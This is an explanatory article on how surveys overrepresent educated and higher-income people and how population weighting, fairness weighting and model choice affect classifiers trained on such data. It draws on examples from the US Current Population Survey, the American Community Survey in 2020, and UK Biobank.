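# Education and employment skew in survey training data, and what reweighting can correct

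## What is a skewed survey sample, and what does weighting change?

A survey questions some members of a population to learn about all of them. The sample is skewed when its mix of people differs from the population's, for example when it has too many university graduates or too few people out of work. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this with weights, numbers that make some respondents count for more and others for less. The skew also matters in machine learning, because many models learn from survey answers. A classifier, which is a program that learns from already categorized cases how to categorize new ones, can only find patterns among the people who took part.

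The target population is the set of people for whom the results should hold, such as every adult in a country or the customers of one firm. A sample is skewed only relative to a target population. Patients in a clinic's waiting room, for example, could be a good sample of that clinic's patients but a very poor sample of the country's population.

### How the mix goes wrong

A researcher needs a list of people to contact, or some substitute for one, which survey statisticians call the sampling frame. Coverage error is the mismatch between the frame and the target population. The paper behind a Meta weighting package, *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), gives online surveys as a common case today, since their frame is people with internet access. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) puts the share of US adults who never go online at 5%, and an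 online panel cannot include any of them.

Nonresponse is a separate problem, in which someone the researcher selected from the frame refuses, is out, or forgets. Self-selection is the broader term for participation that depends on the respondent's own choice. It covers both the decision to answer an invitation and opt-in panels, where people sign themselves up and no researcher drew them from a list. Bailey and Brick therefore distinguish a random-contact survey, in which the researcher chooses at random whom to approach, from a random sample, which would require the people who answer to be random as well.

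The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll is the standard cautionary example, and it had both coverage error and nonresponse. The American magazine polled 10 million people about the presidential election, drawing on its own readers, telephone lists and club membership lists. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine forecast a decisive win for Alfred Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. The lists underrepresented poorer voters, but Sarig and colleagues cite later research that attributes the wrong forecast more to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. Neither error shrinks as the sample grows, so the large number of replies did not make the forecast more accurate.

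Nonresponse biases an average by roughly the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between participants and nonparticipants. *Evaluating Survey Quality in Today's Complex Environment* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2016), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives this rule of thumb.

Suppose 30% of a population hold a degree, and a polling firm invites 10,000 people at random. Degree holders reply at a rate of 20% and everyone else at a little under 6%, so the firm gets 1,000 respondents, 600 of them with a degree. Degree holders make up 60% of those who replied and 26.7% of the 9,000 who didn't. Multiplying this 33.3-point difference by the nonresponse rate of 0.9, as the rule requires, gives 30 points, which is the gap between the sample's 60% and the population's 30%.

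The rule has two factors, so a low response rate alone doesn't show that a result is biased. If the 9,000 people who didn't reply had resembled the 1,000 who did, the second factor would have been zero, and so would the bias. The bias also varies between questions in the same survey. A sample can be badly wrong on education but nearly right on anything unrelated to who replies.

Some skew is deliberate. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey oversamples older adults and members of minority groups so that researchers can make precise estimates for each group, as Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*. The survey's designers know each person's chance of selection, so they can publish weights that correct the imbalance. When skew comes from nonresponse, nobody knows each person's chance of responding, and analysts have to estimate it.

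### From questionnaire to training data

Survey answers can serve as a model's features, the facts about a person from which it predicts, or as the outcome it predicts. Often one survey supplies both. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used a study that follows American children from birth. They built more than 15,000 features from interviews and assessments up to age 9, then used them to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, including household income and school suspension. The full sample has 4,242 families, half of which the team held back for a final check. It is skewed by design, with extra births to unmarried mothers.

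A more familiar case is UCI Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the dataset to the 1994 Current Population Survey, a US government survey, and counts more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use it. The dataset still has a column named "fnlwgt", for final weight. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports values in that column from 13,492 to 1,490,400, a more than hundredfold range, then drops the column, as related work had suggested. Training a model on the remaining columns in the ordinary way counts every respondent equally.

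Answers can also serve as labels on other material. People judge an image, a comment or a chatbot's reply, and a model learns to reproduce their judgements. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that this work closely resembles a web survey, with a prompt, a set of answer choices and a person who decided to take part. To illustrate the risk, they describe a keen cyclist who agrees to label photographs of blocked bike lanes and also sees violations where others would not. The skew here comes from the people judging the material, and can occur even if the material itself is perfectly representative.

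### Weighting the sample back

Post-stratification is the simplest correction. The analyst divides the population into cells, here degree holders and everyone else, and gives each respondent a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| Group | Population share | Respondents | Sample share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30% | 600 | 60% | 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 | 300 |
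| No degree | 70% | 400 | 40% | 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75 | 700 |

The weighted counts are 300 degree holders and 700 others, which matches the target population's mix. Weights that correct a sample in this way are called population weights. Sarig and colleagues also multiply every weight by the population size divided by the sample size, so in a population of one million, each degree holder in the sample would represent 500 people and each of the others 1,750. This scaling doesn't change the ratio between the weights, which is what corrects the skew.

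If 80% of the degree holders in the sample and 60% of the others are in work, the raw sample has 720 of 1,000 people in work, or 72%. After weighting, the figure is 0.3 × 80% plus 0.7 × 60%, or 66%. Training a classifier means searching for the model with the smallest total error over the records. Weighting multiplies each record's error by its weight, so a mistake about a person without a degree adds three and a half times as much to the total as a mistake about a graduate. Evaluation can use the weights too, and Oh and colleagues point out that the score then estimates performance in the population instead of describing performance in the sample.

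The population shares have to come from outside the survey. They can come from a census or from a reference sample, which is a second dataset that is assumed to represent the target population and shares features with the survey but lacks the outcome. With many features, the cells contain too few respondents, so analysts use raking or propensity weights instead. Raking matches each feature's total separately and is the standard method at the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Propensity weights are based on each person's estimated chance of being in the sample.

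Weighting costs precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights sum to 300 + 700 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 600 × 0.25 + 400 × 3.0625 = 1,375. Kish's formula divides the square of the first sum by the second, which gives 1,000,000 / 1,375, or about 727. The firm paid for 1,000 interviews, but its estimates about the whole population have roughly the precision of 727. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome.

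Weighting adds no information about people without a degree, because the data still contain only 400 of them. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on their 60% employment rate is about 2.4 percentage points both before and after weighting, since all 400 carry the same weight and it cancels out. A sample in the right proportions would have included 700 such people and reduced the standard error to about 1.9 points. The shortage can be a bigger problem for a classifier. If the sample contains two welders over 55 with no degree, weighting makes them count as 3.5 people, but the model still has only two examples of such workers to learn from.

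Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who respond resemble those who do not, as Bailey and Brick state. Suppose the true employment rate among people without a degree is 50%, but the survey found 60% because employed people were more likely to reply. The true rate for the whole population is then 59%. Weighting moves the estimate from 72% to 66%, which is still seven points too high. Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target population has some chance of being in the sample, because no weight can make up for a group with no respondents.

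### Measures of fairness

A model can be accurate on average but treat groups very differently, and several measures can detect this. For example, a classifier that identifies people who are out of work, perhaps so that an agency can offer them help, might produce these results on the same 1,000 respondents.

| | Degree (600) | No degree (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of work | 96 | 96 |
| Flagged, in work | 24 | 24 |
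| Not flagged, out of work | 24 | 64 |
| Not flagged, in work | 456 | 216 |

Demographic parity means that groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The classifier flags 120 of 600 degree holders (20%) and 120 of 400 people without degrees (30%), so it misses parity by 10 percentage points.

The false negative rate is the share of actual positive cases that a classifier misses. It is 24 of 120 (20%) for degree holders and 64 of 160 (40%) for the rest, so out-of-work people without a degree are twice as likely as those with one to get no offer of help. Ding and colleagues use equal opportunity, which holds when the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) is equal across groups.

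The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a classifier flags by mistake. Here the two rates are 5% (24 of 480) and 10% (24 of 240).

Many classifiers attach a probability, or score, to each prediction. A model is calibrated for a group if its scores match the actual rates in that group, so that about 80% of members who score 0.8 are positive cases. If this model gives 0.8 to everyone it flags, those scores are calibrated in both groups, because 96 of the 120 people flagged in each group are out of work. If it gives 0.12 to everyone else, the score is about right for the 760 unflagged people overall, since 88 of them are out of work. But it is too high for unflagged degree holders, 5% of whom are out of work, and too low for the others, 23% of whom are.

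Accuracy by group is a poor substitute for any of these. Ding and colleagues report that a standard model trained on UCI Adult is right for 85% of people overall and for 92.7% of women. The higher figure doesn't show that the model favours women, because $50,000 was the 89th percentile of women's incomes in 1994. A model that predicted every woman earned less than that would be right about 89% of the time but would miss every high-earning woman, a false negative rate of 100%.

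### Two operations under one name

"Reweighting" can also mean applying fairness weights, which is quite different from the correction above. Fairness weights based on the method of the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders make group membership and outcome statistically independent in the training data. *LiLAW* (2025), a paper on adaptive weighting, describes similar early fairness methods that assigned weights by group and label before training. Population weights depend on a person's features and on outside knowledge of the population. They don't depend on the outcome, so every degree holder in the example gets 0.5, whether in work or not, and in the weighted data 80% of degree holders are still in work, against 60% of the others. Fairness weights would remove that gap from the training data and can be calculated without a census.

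One kind of weighting can change a sample that the other leaves unchanged. In a perfectly representative sample, every population weight is 1, but the fairness weights differ from 1 if the groups' employment rates differ. In the lopsided sample of 600 and 400, if both groups have the same employment rate, the fairness weights are all 1 and the population weights are 0.5 and 1.75.

Researchers also judge the two kinds of weights by different standards. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, 2025) compared ways of setting weights for fairness on eleven public datasets. It scored the resulting models on predictive performance together with demographic parity or differences in false negatives between subgroups, and did not score how well the weighted data matched a target population. The difference is easy to miss in code because a training routine that accepts a column of weights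 will take either kind.

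## Why do surveys overrepresent educated people, and how large is the skew?

Researchers may run a survey in an unusual place, fail to reach some of the people there, meet refusals, and lose participants between interviews. Better-educated and better-paid people are often the most likely to remain in the sample. The size of this skew varies widely, and employment doesn't always follow the same pattern.

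### Where people drop out

A random sample of one city's residents can at best represent that city. If the city has a large university, even a well-run survey there will probably overrepresent educated people, because residents are likely to have more schooling than the country as a whole.

Then the interviewers have to reach people. The Current Population Survey (CPS), which supplies the official US unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households a month and tries to interview each one eight times. Interviewers normally visit in the first month, prefer to visit in the fifth, and mostly telephone in the others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPS Response Rates*, response tends to be lower in the first and fifth months, probably because interviewers find nobody at home or have more trouble establishing rapport.

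Telephone interviews miss anyone whose number the interviewer doesn't have. In spring 2020, the US Census Bureau stopped home visits for another of its surveys, the American Community Survey (ACS), because of the pandemic. *Addressing Nonresponse Bias in the American Community Survey During the Pandemic* (Rothbaum, Eggleston and colleagues, 2021) reports that interviewers then failed to contact about 40% of the households assigned to them, compared with less than 0.1% in 2019. Noncitizens were among the groups most affected, because they rely more than others on in-person interviews.

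Some people refuse to take part even when an interviewer reaches them. The Census Bureau can use wage records from the tax authority to compare households that answered the Current Population Survey (CPS) with those that didn't. The bureau's *How Did the Pandemic Affect Survey Response* (2022) found that higher earners had remained more likely to respond since 2020, even after controlling for other characteristics. Weighting a sample to match the population on those characteristics alone would therefore leave some of the income skew. The wage records don't explain why higher earners respond more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists privacy concerns among the main reasons for nonresponse, along with failed contact and people being unavailable when interviewers call.

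Any study that returns to its participants selects among them again. One follow-up to a German health study, *ADHD and associated psychopathology in older adults in a German community sample*, approached 2,342 earlier participants, all of whom had agreed to further contact, and analysed 539. Some of the drop came from limiting the analysis to people aged 40 or over, rather than from refusal. The researchers also excluded anyone who returned an incomplete questionnaire, which is another way to lose people who find forms difficult.

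### Employment can be skewed in either direction

Because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly, it has information about people who later miss an interview. *How Does the Dramatic Rise of CPS Nonresponse Impact Labor Market Indicators?* (Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott, 2022) uses data from 1998 to 2019 to compare people whose households answered the first two interviews with people whose households skipped the second. At the first interview, 61.2% of the first group were employed, compared with 66.4% of the second group. The pattern was similar for people who missed the first interview and joined at the second. Both comparisons suggest that the survey disproportionately misses employed people.

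People with jobs are less often at home, but a rough check using the paper's counts suggests that this isn't the main cause of the employment skew. Among people whose households refused the second interview, 65.9% had been in work at the first. Among those lost for all other reasons, such as nobody being home, the figure works out at 66.8%. If absence were the main cause, the second figure should be well above the first. Busy people may also refuse more often.

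Between 2010 and 2020, nonresponse among occupied households rose from 8% to 18%, and refusals tripled. Bernhardt and colleagues estimate that, even after the official weighting, nonresponse accounts for 10% of the reported fall in labour force participation (the share of people working or looking for work) from 2000 to 2020. They found little effect on the unemployment rate. Their method fills in a household's missing months using the months when it did respond, so it can't cover households that never responded, which accounted for roughly a third of nonresponse.

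Other factors have the opposite effect. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* points out that young people respond less and have higher unemployment, so a sample with too few young people will also have too few unemployed people unless weights correct for age. The 2020 ACS had too few unemployed people even after weighting. It put unemployment at 6.5%, while the official rate, from the CPS, was 8.1%. The ACS figure had been higher than the CPS figure in every year from 2010 to 2019.

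In 2019, the employment rate was roughly 60.5% in the ACS and 60.8% in the CPS, the source of the official figures. In 2020, it was roughly 58.5% in the ACS and 56.7% in the CPS. These rates are calculated from each survey's unemployment and participation rates. Some of the change in the gap may come from how people understood the two surveys' questions during the pandemic, and the CPS had nonresponse problems of its own. Still, an analyst can't assume a survey contains too many or too few workers without comparing it with another source.

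### A university city: the Gutenberg Brain Study

The Gutenberg Brain Study recruits healthy adults aged 18 to 75 in Mainz, a university city in south-west Germany. In *Discriminative machine learning for maximal representative subsampling* (2023), Hauptmann, Fellenz and colleagues in Mainz used the study to test a method for correcting skewed samples. They analysed 579 participants in a telephone survey on whether resilience, the capacity to recover from stress, is related to voting. Participants were asked before an election whether they intended to vote, and again afterwards whether they had.

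For *Population-based validation of a German version of the Brief Resilience Scale*, Chmitorz, Wenzel and colleagues (2018) drew names at random from the official register of residents. They sent each person a letter, then a second letter after two weeks to anyone who hadn't replied. Staff screened volunteers by telephone and excluded people for reasons that included insufficient German, known learning disabilities, substance dependence and regular use of prescribed psychoactive medication. Several of these criteria probably removed people with less schooling or no job, although the team imposed them for medical and practical reasons.

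Hauptmann and colleagues say the data overrepresent people with higher education and higher incomes, and attribute this mainly to the university. They add that people who are resilient or interested in politics may have been more willing to take part. They conclude that the results don't generalise to the whole German population.

Chmitorz and colleagues give figures for a larger group of 1,481 participants from the same study, alongside a national sample of 1,128 adults from the Allensbach Institute, a polling organisation:

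| | Mainz participants | Allensbach sample |
|---|---|---|
| Higher schooling (up to 12 years) | 72% | 42% |
| Women | 62% | 52% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 31% | 16% |
| Average age | 43 | 51 |

The education gap is 30 percentage points, as large as the one in the invented polling example. Post-stratifying on schooling alone would give the more educated group a weight of about 0.6 and everyone else about 2. Part of the gap may reflect age, if younger Germans have spent longer in school. Separating the effect of the city from that of self-selection would require schooling figures for all of Mainz.

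To correct the sample, Hauptmann and colleagues used two reference samples. One came from GESIS, a German social science institute, and covers German speakers who live permanently in Germany. It has 4,249 people, or 3,869 after the team removed those with missing answers. Interviewers collected the other, the Allensbach sample, face to face in August and September 2016. It has 1,128 people, or 1,082 after the same removal.

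Allensbach gave its interviewers quotas for age, sex, education, occupational position, region and city size, based on official statistics. The quotas make the sample match Germany on those traits. They can't guarantee that the people who agreed to an interview resemble others of the same age and education, so the reference sample is only assumed to be representative in other respects. Hauptmann and Kramer (2026) later found, in *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling*, that Mainz differed most from this reference sample in employment status, education and occupation.

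### A national survey in a bad year: the ACS in 2020

The American Community Survey, the largest household survey in the United States, samples about 3.5 million addresses a year. Households first receive invitations by mail to answer online, on paper or by telephone. Interviewers then follow up with a subsample of those that haven't replied.

The pandemic disrupted both self-response and interviewing. The Census Bureau closed its mailing centre in March 2020 and sent nothing to households due to receive their first invitation in April, May or June. Only 6% to 7% of those households responded without an interviewer, compared with an average of 63.6% in 2019. Among households assigned to interviewers, the response rate fell to 45.6% in April, from more than 80% the year before. Completed interviews for the whole year fell from 2.06 million to 1.41 million.

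A random loss of that size would have widened the margins of error without biasing the results, but Rothbaum and colleagues describe changes too large to be real. The share of adults with at least a bachelor's degree rose by 2.3 percentage points in a year. It had never risen by more than 0.7 points in the preceding years, and graduation records showed no such surge. The married share rose by 1.3 points, though it usually moved by 0.3 or less. Median household income appeared to grow by 5.5% after inflation. The survey also implied 3.2 million additional single-family homes, in a year when the total number of homes rose by 1.1 million.

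These figures already reflected the standard weights, which adjust for location, building type, age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, but not for education or income. The Bureau decided the results fell short of its quality standards, withheld the usual one-year data, and published experimental estimates with new weights instead.

The new weights depend on knowing something about the households that didn't answer. Where they could, Bureau staff linked the sampled addresses to tax returns, wage records, Social Security data, the 2010 census and commercial data on home values. They then used entropy balancing, which finds the weights that stay as close as possible to the starting weights while making the respondents match a list of targets:

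minimise Σ wᵢ log(wᵢ / qᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ = tⱼ for every characteristic j

Here qᵢ is household i's starting weight, which reflects its chance of selection, and wᵢ is its new weight. xᵢⱼ records one characteristic of the household, for example 1 if its wages are below $25,000 and 0 if not, and tⱼ is the target share for that characteristic. Suppose 20% of all sampled households had wages that low, but only 15% of respondents did. The new weights would have to raise the respondents' share to 20% while also matching the targets for all the other characteristics. A second stage then matched individuals to population totals by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin, and gave each month of interviews equal weight.

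The new weights removed most of the implausible changes:

| Change from 2019 to 2020 | Standard weights | Entropy-balancing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income, after inflation | +5.5% | +0.2% |
| Poverty rate | −0.96 points | −0.20 points |
| Married share of people over 15 | +1.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Owner-occupied share of homes | +2.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Single-family share of homes | +1.8 points | +0.1 points |

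The reweighting lowered median income by 3.8% in 2020 and raised it by 1.3% in 2019. It also gave less weight to people with college degrees in 2020 and more weight to better-educated people in 2019, which reduced the jump in education levels between the two years.

The education result is a useful test because the Bureau had no records of anyone's schooling, so the correction worked only through related traits, above all income. The weighted sample also closely matched tax records, but this was expected because the weights were designed to match them.

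The 2020 unemployment estimate improved much less, rising from 6.5% to 6.8%, still below the official 8.1%. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that annual tax records may be too coarse to capture jobs lost and regained within a year.

Record linkage also leaves some people out. Raze, Perales and Landivar warn in *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* that the Bureau's system fails to assign some people an identifier, which can bias analyses of linked data. Earlier research cited by Rothbaum and colleagues found that these failures were more common among immigrants, recent movers, people with low incomes and people without jobs. The new weights account for whether a household could be linked, but they can't incorporate income records that weren't found.

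### Nonresponse since 2020

Nonresponse bias in the CPS persisted after the lockdowns. Each spring the survey adds questions about the previous year's income, and these supply the official US income and poverty figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024) compared the published figures with estimates that used weights based on linked records. Median incomes and poverty rates didn't differ significantly for the 2017 to 2019 surveys, but in every survey from 2020 to 2024, nonresponse raised income estimates by about 2% to 3% and lowered poverty rate estimates by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

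The response rate for the main CPS interview fell from 82% in March 2019 to 67% in March 2024. Corp Magazine's *U.S. Household Incomes Rose Slightly Last Year* reports a rate for the income supplement, which uses a different, weighted measure, of 62.0% in 2025, almost unchanged from 61.7% the year before. The federal government shutdown then led to the cancellation of the October 2025 household survey results (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*). The two agencies that run the CPS are developing an online response option, which could bring back some people who are rarely at home but may also change the mix of respondents again.

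Many machine learning researchers use the ACS through Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks that Ding and colleagues built from it to replace UCI Adult. The tasks include predicting whether a person has a job or earns more than $50,000. The size of the skew depends on the year of the data. Hauptmann and colleagues used California records from 2018, before the pandemic, when the survey's response rates were usually above 90%. But even in 2019, before the nonresponse adjustments, respondents had higher incomes than the full set of sampled households, so a model trained on the unweighted records would learn from a mildly skewed sample. The skew would be considerably larger with records from 2020.

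## How does a classifier learn the skew?

A sample with too many graduates can harm a classifier in three ways, though it doesn't always do so. A model that applies one rule to groups that differ will fit the rule to the group with the most records. Estimates for a group with few records are noisy. If people's outcomes affect whether they take part, the data can also contain patterns that don't exist in the population.

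### One rule for groups that differ

Suppose an agency wants to predict which part-time workers need support, such as help finding a full-time job. 30% of those with a degree need it, compared with 60% of those without one. The agency records who works part-time but not who has a degree, so its model can only estimate a single rate for all part-time workers. It flags all of them if that rate is above 50%.

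The estimate depends on the mix of people in the training data. If part-time workers have the same education mix as everyone else in the polling example, degree holders make up 60% of them in the sample and 30% in the population:

- Sample: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%, so the model flags nobody.
- Population: 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%, so the model flags everybody.

Among 1,000 part-time workers in the population, 90 of the 300 degree holders and 420 of the 700 others need support. The table shows which workers each rule misclassifies, including a new rule that uses education.

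| Rule | Degree, missed | No degree, missed | Degree, flagged needlessly | No degree, flagged needlessly | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 90 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 510 |
| Flag everybody | 0 | 0 | 210 | 280 | 490 |
| Flag people without a degree | 90 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 370 |

The model trained on the skewed sample flags nobody, so it leaves 510 people without the help they need, 420 of whom have no degree. It would still look acceptable in a test on the sample, where flagging nobody is right for 58% of people, compared with 49% in the population. Demographic parity and equal opportunity wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a rule that treats everyone alike satisfies both.

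Population weights would raise the estimate from 42% to 51% and reverse the decision. The new decision is the best single rule for the population, but it makes only 20 fewer errors, and most of its needless flags fall on people without a degree. The size of the skew is also a poor guide to its effect here. The decision changes when degree holders make up a third of the data, so a sample with 35% degree holders produces the same wrong rule as one with 60%.

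*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) describes the same mechanism with college admissions. In its example, students in the majority hire tutors for the SAT, a US admissions test, take it several times and report only their best score, so a given score predicts different college results for them than for the minority. A classifier that ignores group membership and can't fit both groups will fit the majority, because the majority contributes more to the total error. In a skewed survey, the group with the most records may be a minority of the population, as degree holders are here.

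The balance between groups can also be a deliberate choice. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single model that serves two groups and minimises

λ × (error in one group) + (1 − λ) × (error in the other)

For degree holders, λ is 0.6 in the raw sample and 0.3 with population weights. A designer who wants both groups to count equally would set it to 0.5. In the part-time example, this gives an estimate of 45%, so the model would again flag nobody. Weighting the groups equally can therefore lead to the opposite decision from weighting them to match the population.

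### Why education as a feature can make weights unnecessary

If the model has education as a feature, it can learn the rule in the table's last row from the skewed sample without any weights. The need for support is 30% among degree holders and 60% among others, whatever share of the sample each group makes up, so weighting wouldn't change either figure. The rule still misses all 90 degree holders who need help, and only more information about them could change that.

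This situation is called covariate shift. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) defines it as a shift in which the mix of features, P(x), differs between the sample and the population, but the chance of the outcome for a person with given features, P(y | x), is the same in both. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on prediction from tables of data, explains that when selection depends only on the features, P(y | x) stays the same for every kind of person who still appears in the data.

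Whether a skew counts as covariate shift depends on the model's features. In the part-time example, selection depends only on education, so the skew is covariate shift for a model with an education column. Without that column, the only feature is part-time work, and the skew is no longer covariate shift, because a part-time worker's chance of needing support is 42% in the sample and 51% in the population. The two figures differ because part-time workers in the sample have a different mix of education levels.

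Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) demonstrated this with US census data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and deliberately left out education. It was right for 70% of people there, but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Some of the gain may have come from education being a useful predictor anywhere, but it required no new training records from Maryland.

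The model must also be flexible enough to use the right column. A model is well specified if it can represent the true relation. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of well-specified problems, unweighted training finds the best predictor for the target population and needs less data than weighted training. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), if the model is too simple, unweighted training finds the best compromise for the sample, which can be very different from the best one for the population. In the admissions example, a model could include group membership but still assume that each extra SAT point means the same for everyone. It would then have to compromise between the groups, so weights would affect the result.

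### Too few records

A flexible model avoids that compromise by learning separately about each kind of person, but it then has fewer records for each estimate. Suppose 60% of all part-time welders without a degree need support, so the model should flag them. If the data include only five, there is a 32% chance that fewer than half of those five need support, and the model would then learn to flag none. The chance of this mistake falls to about 15% with 25 records and 2% with 101.

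Weighting can't help here, because it adds no welders. Even a sample with the right education mix would include only about nine, which would reduce the chance of a mistake to 27%. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about pregnant people in a medical dataset. If they are 5% of the target population, even perfect random sampling leaves a model with few examples of them.

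*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) separates this problem from others by dividing the gap in error between two groups into three parts:

gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

N is noise, the error that would remain even with the best possible model. B is bias, the error from a model that is systematically wrong, such as one that must use the same rule for everyone. V is variance, the error from estimates that change with each new sample. Unequal sample sizes can cause a gap in variance, which more records would reduce. A gap in noise may shrink only if researchers measure more variables. Weights can change the bias, but they often increase the variance. Hauptmann and Kramer found that two common weighting methods tended to do this because some records received much larger weights than others.

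Fallah and colleagues show that when two groups share a model, noise from a small sample can raise one group's error and lower the other's, even when the overall loss is slight. Their analysis, mainly of linear models, also suggests how many people to recruit from each group. If the groups are alike, a researcher should collect more records from the group that matters more to the objective and has more varied features. If the relation between features and outcome differs greatly between the groups, and the researcher has no other information about the features, the group sizes should be closer to equal.

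Training data can also leave out a group entirely. In another test, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under. It was right for 66% of the general population, while a new model trained on people of all ages was right for 73%. Reweighting the original data could not have produced this improvement, because the data contained no one over 25.

However, a shortage of records doesn't always do much damage. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, but not from the test data. They found that this caused less discrimination than researchers usually claim, and that incorrect labels combined with features that reveal group membership could be far more harmful. The part-time example suggests one explanation. If 60% of both groups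 had needed support, a model could have learned the right rule from either group alone. The groups in these experiments differed in traits such as sex, age and ethnicity, so the results may not apply to education.

### When the outcome affects who takes part

The examples so far assume that people with the same features are equally likely to respond, whatever their outcome. Suppose instead that a survey firm invites a population of 10,000 people, in which 20% of degree holders and 20% of others are out of work. Degree holders reply at a rate of 20% whether or not they have a job. People without a degree reply at the same rate if they are out of work and so have time, but at only 5% if they have a job.

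| | Population | Reply rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, out of work | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Degree, in work | 2,400 | 20% | 480 |
| No degree, out of work | 1,400 | 20% | 280 |
| No degree, in work | 5,600 | 5% | 280 |

Among the respondents, 20% of degree holders are out of work, compared with 50% of those without a degree. A classifier trained on these answers would learn that people without a degree are much more likely to be out of work, although the population has no such difference. With more respondents or a more flexible model, the classifier would only learn the false pattern more precisely.

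Weighting by education makes the estimate of how many people are out of work less accurate. The raw sample gives an estimate of 34%, while the true share is 20%. Weights that restore the population's 30% share of degree holders raise the estimate to 41%, because they give more influence to the group with the distorted rate.

Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causes "collide" in one effect, here participation. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with two independent coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. Anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows the other coin is a head. They also found a possible real case in a study of families in the Avon area of England. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking had no clear link with whether a mother had a degree (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no link). The odds ratio was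 1.20 in a smaller study within it, which included only families who had given DNA samples at several ages. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be in this smaller study, and smokers were less likely. The evidence is modest, since the ranges of uncertainty around the two figures overlap.

UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, provides stronger evidence. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for the invited population. The share with a degree was only slightly higher among volunteers, at 33.6% compared with 27.8% in the census. But the link between health and employment differed more. In the census, people who reported poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely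 to be in work than those who didn't, while among volunteers the gap was only about 30 points. Older people in the census were also more likely than younger ones to report poor health, but older volunteers were slightly less likely to.

Selection on the outcome doesn't always create a false link. If people out of work had been four times as likely to reply in both education groups, the survey would have shown 50% out of work in each. Every prediction would be too high, but education would still make no difference. Munafò and colleagues note that this is why logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, can still give correct odds ratios when the outcome affects participation.

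Zhu, Galhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling*, identify when selection makes otherwise fair data unfair. Participation must depend on both the outcome and either the protected trait or something linked to it. The table above meets both conditions if education is the protected trait. Their result assumes unlimited data and a learner that finds the best possible rule, so it doesn't cover noisy estimates or models that are too simple. They warn that most methods for correcting selection bias assume covariate shift, so they can't repair this kind of unfairness.

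Population weights can still help if they use features closely related to the outcome. Van Alten and colleagues calculated weights from traits recorded in both UK Biobank and the census, including education, employment and health. On average, the weights removed 87% of the bias in the relations tested. This test favored the weights, because they were based on the same traits whose relations were being tested. When the team recalculated the weights for each relation without its two traits, the weights still removed about 69% of the bias. In the invented survey, weights based on both education and employment would fully correct the sample, but a reference sample usually doesn't record the outcome.

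### How the bias reaches predictions, and when an audit can find it

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, measure this problem under the name differential sampling bias. It occurs when sampling multiplies the odds of an outcome by some factor Δ (delta) within a subgroup. If the true chance of the outcome is p, the chance in the sample is

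Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

In the table, people without a degree are four times as likely to reply if they are out of work, so Δ is 4 for them. With p = 0.2, the formula gives 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%, which matches the survey. For degree holders Δ is 1, which means no bias. Sampling too many or too few members of a group isn't differential sampling bias if the relation between features and outcome stays the same.

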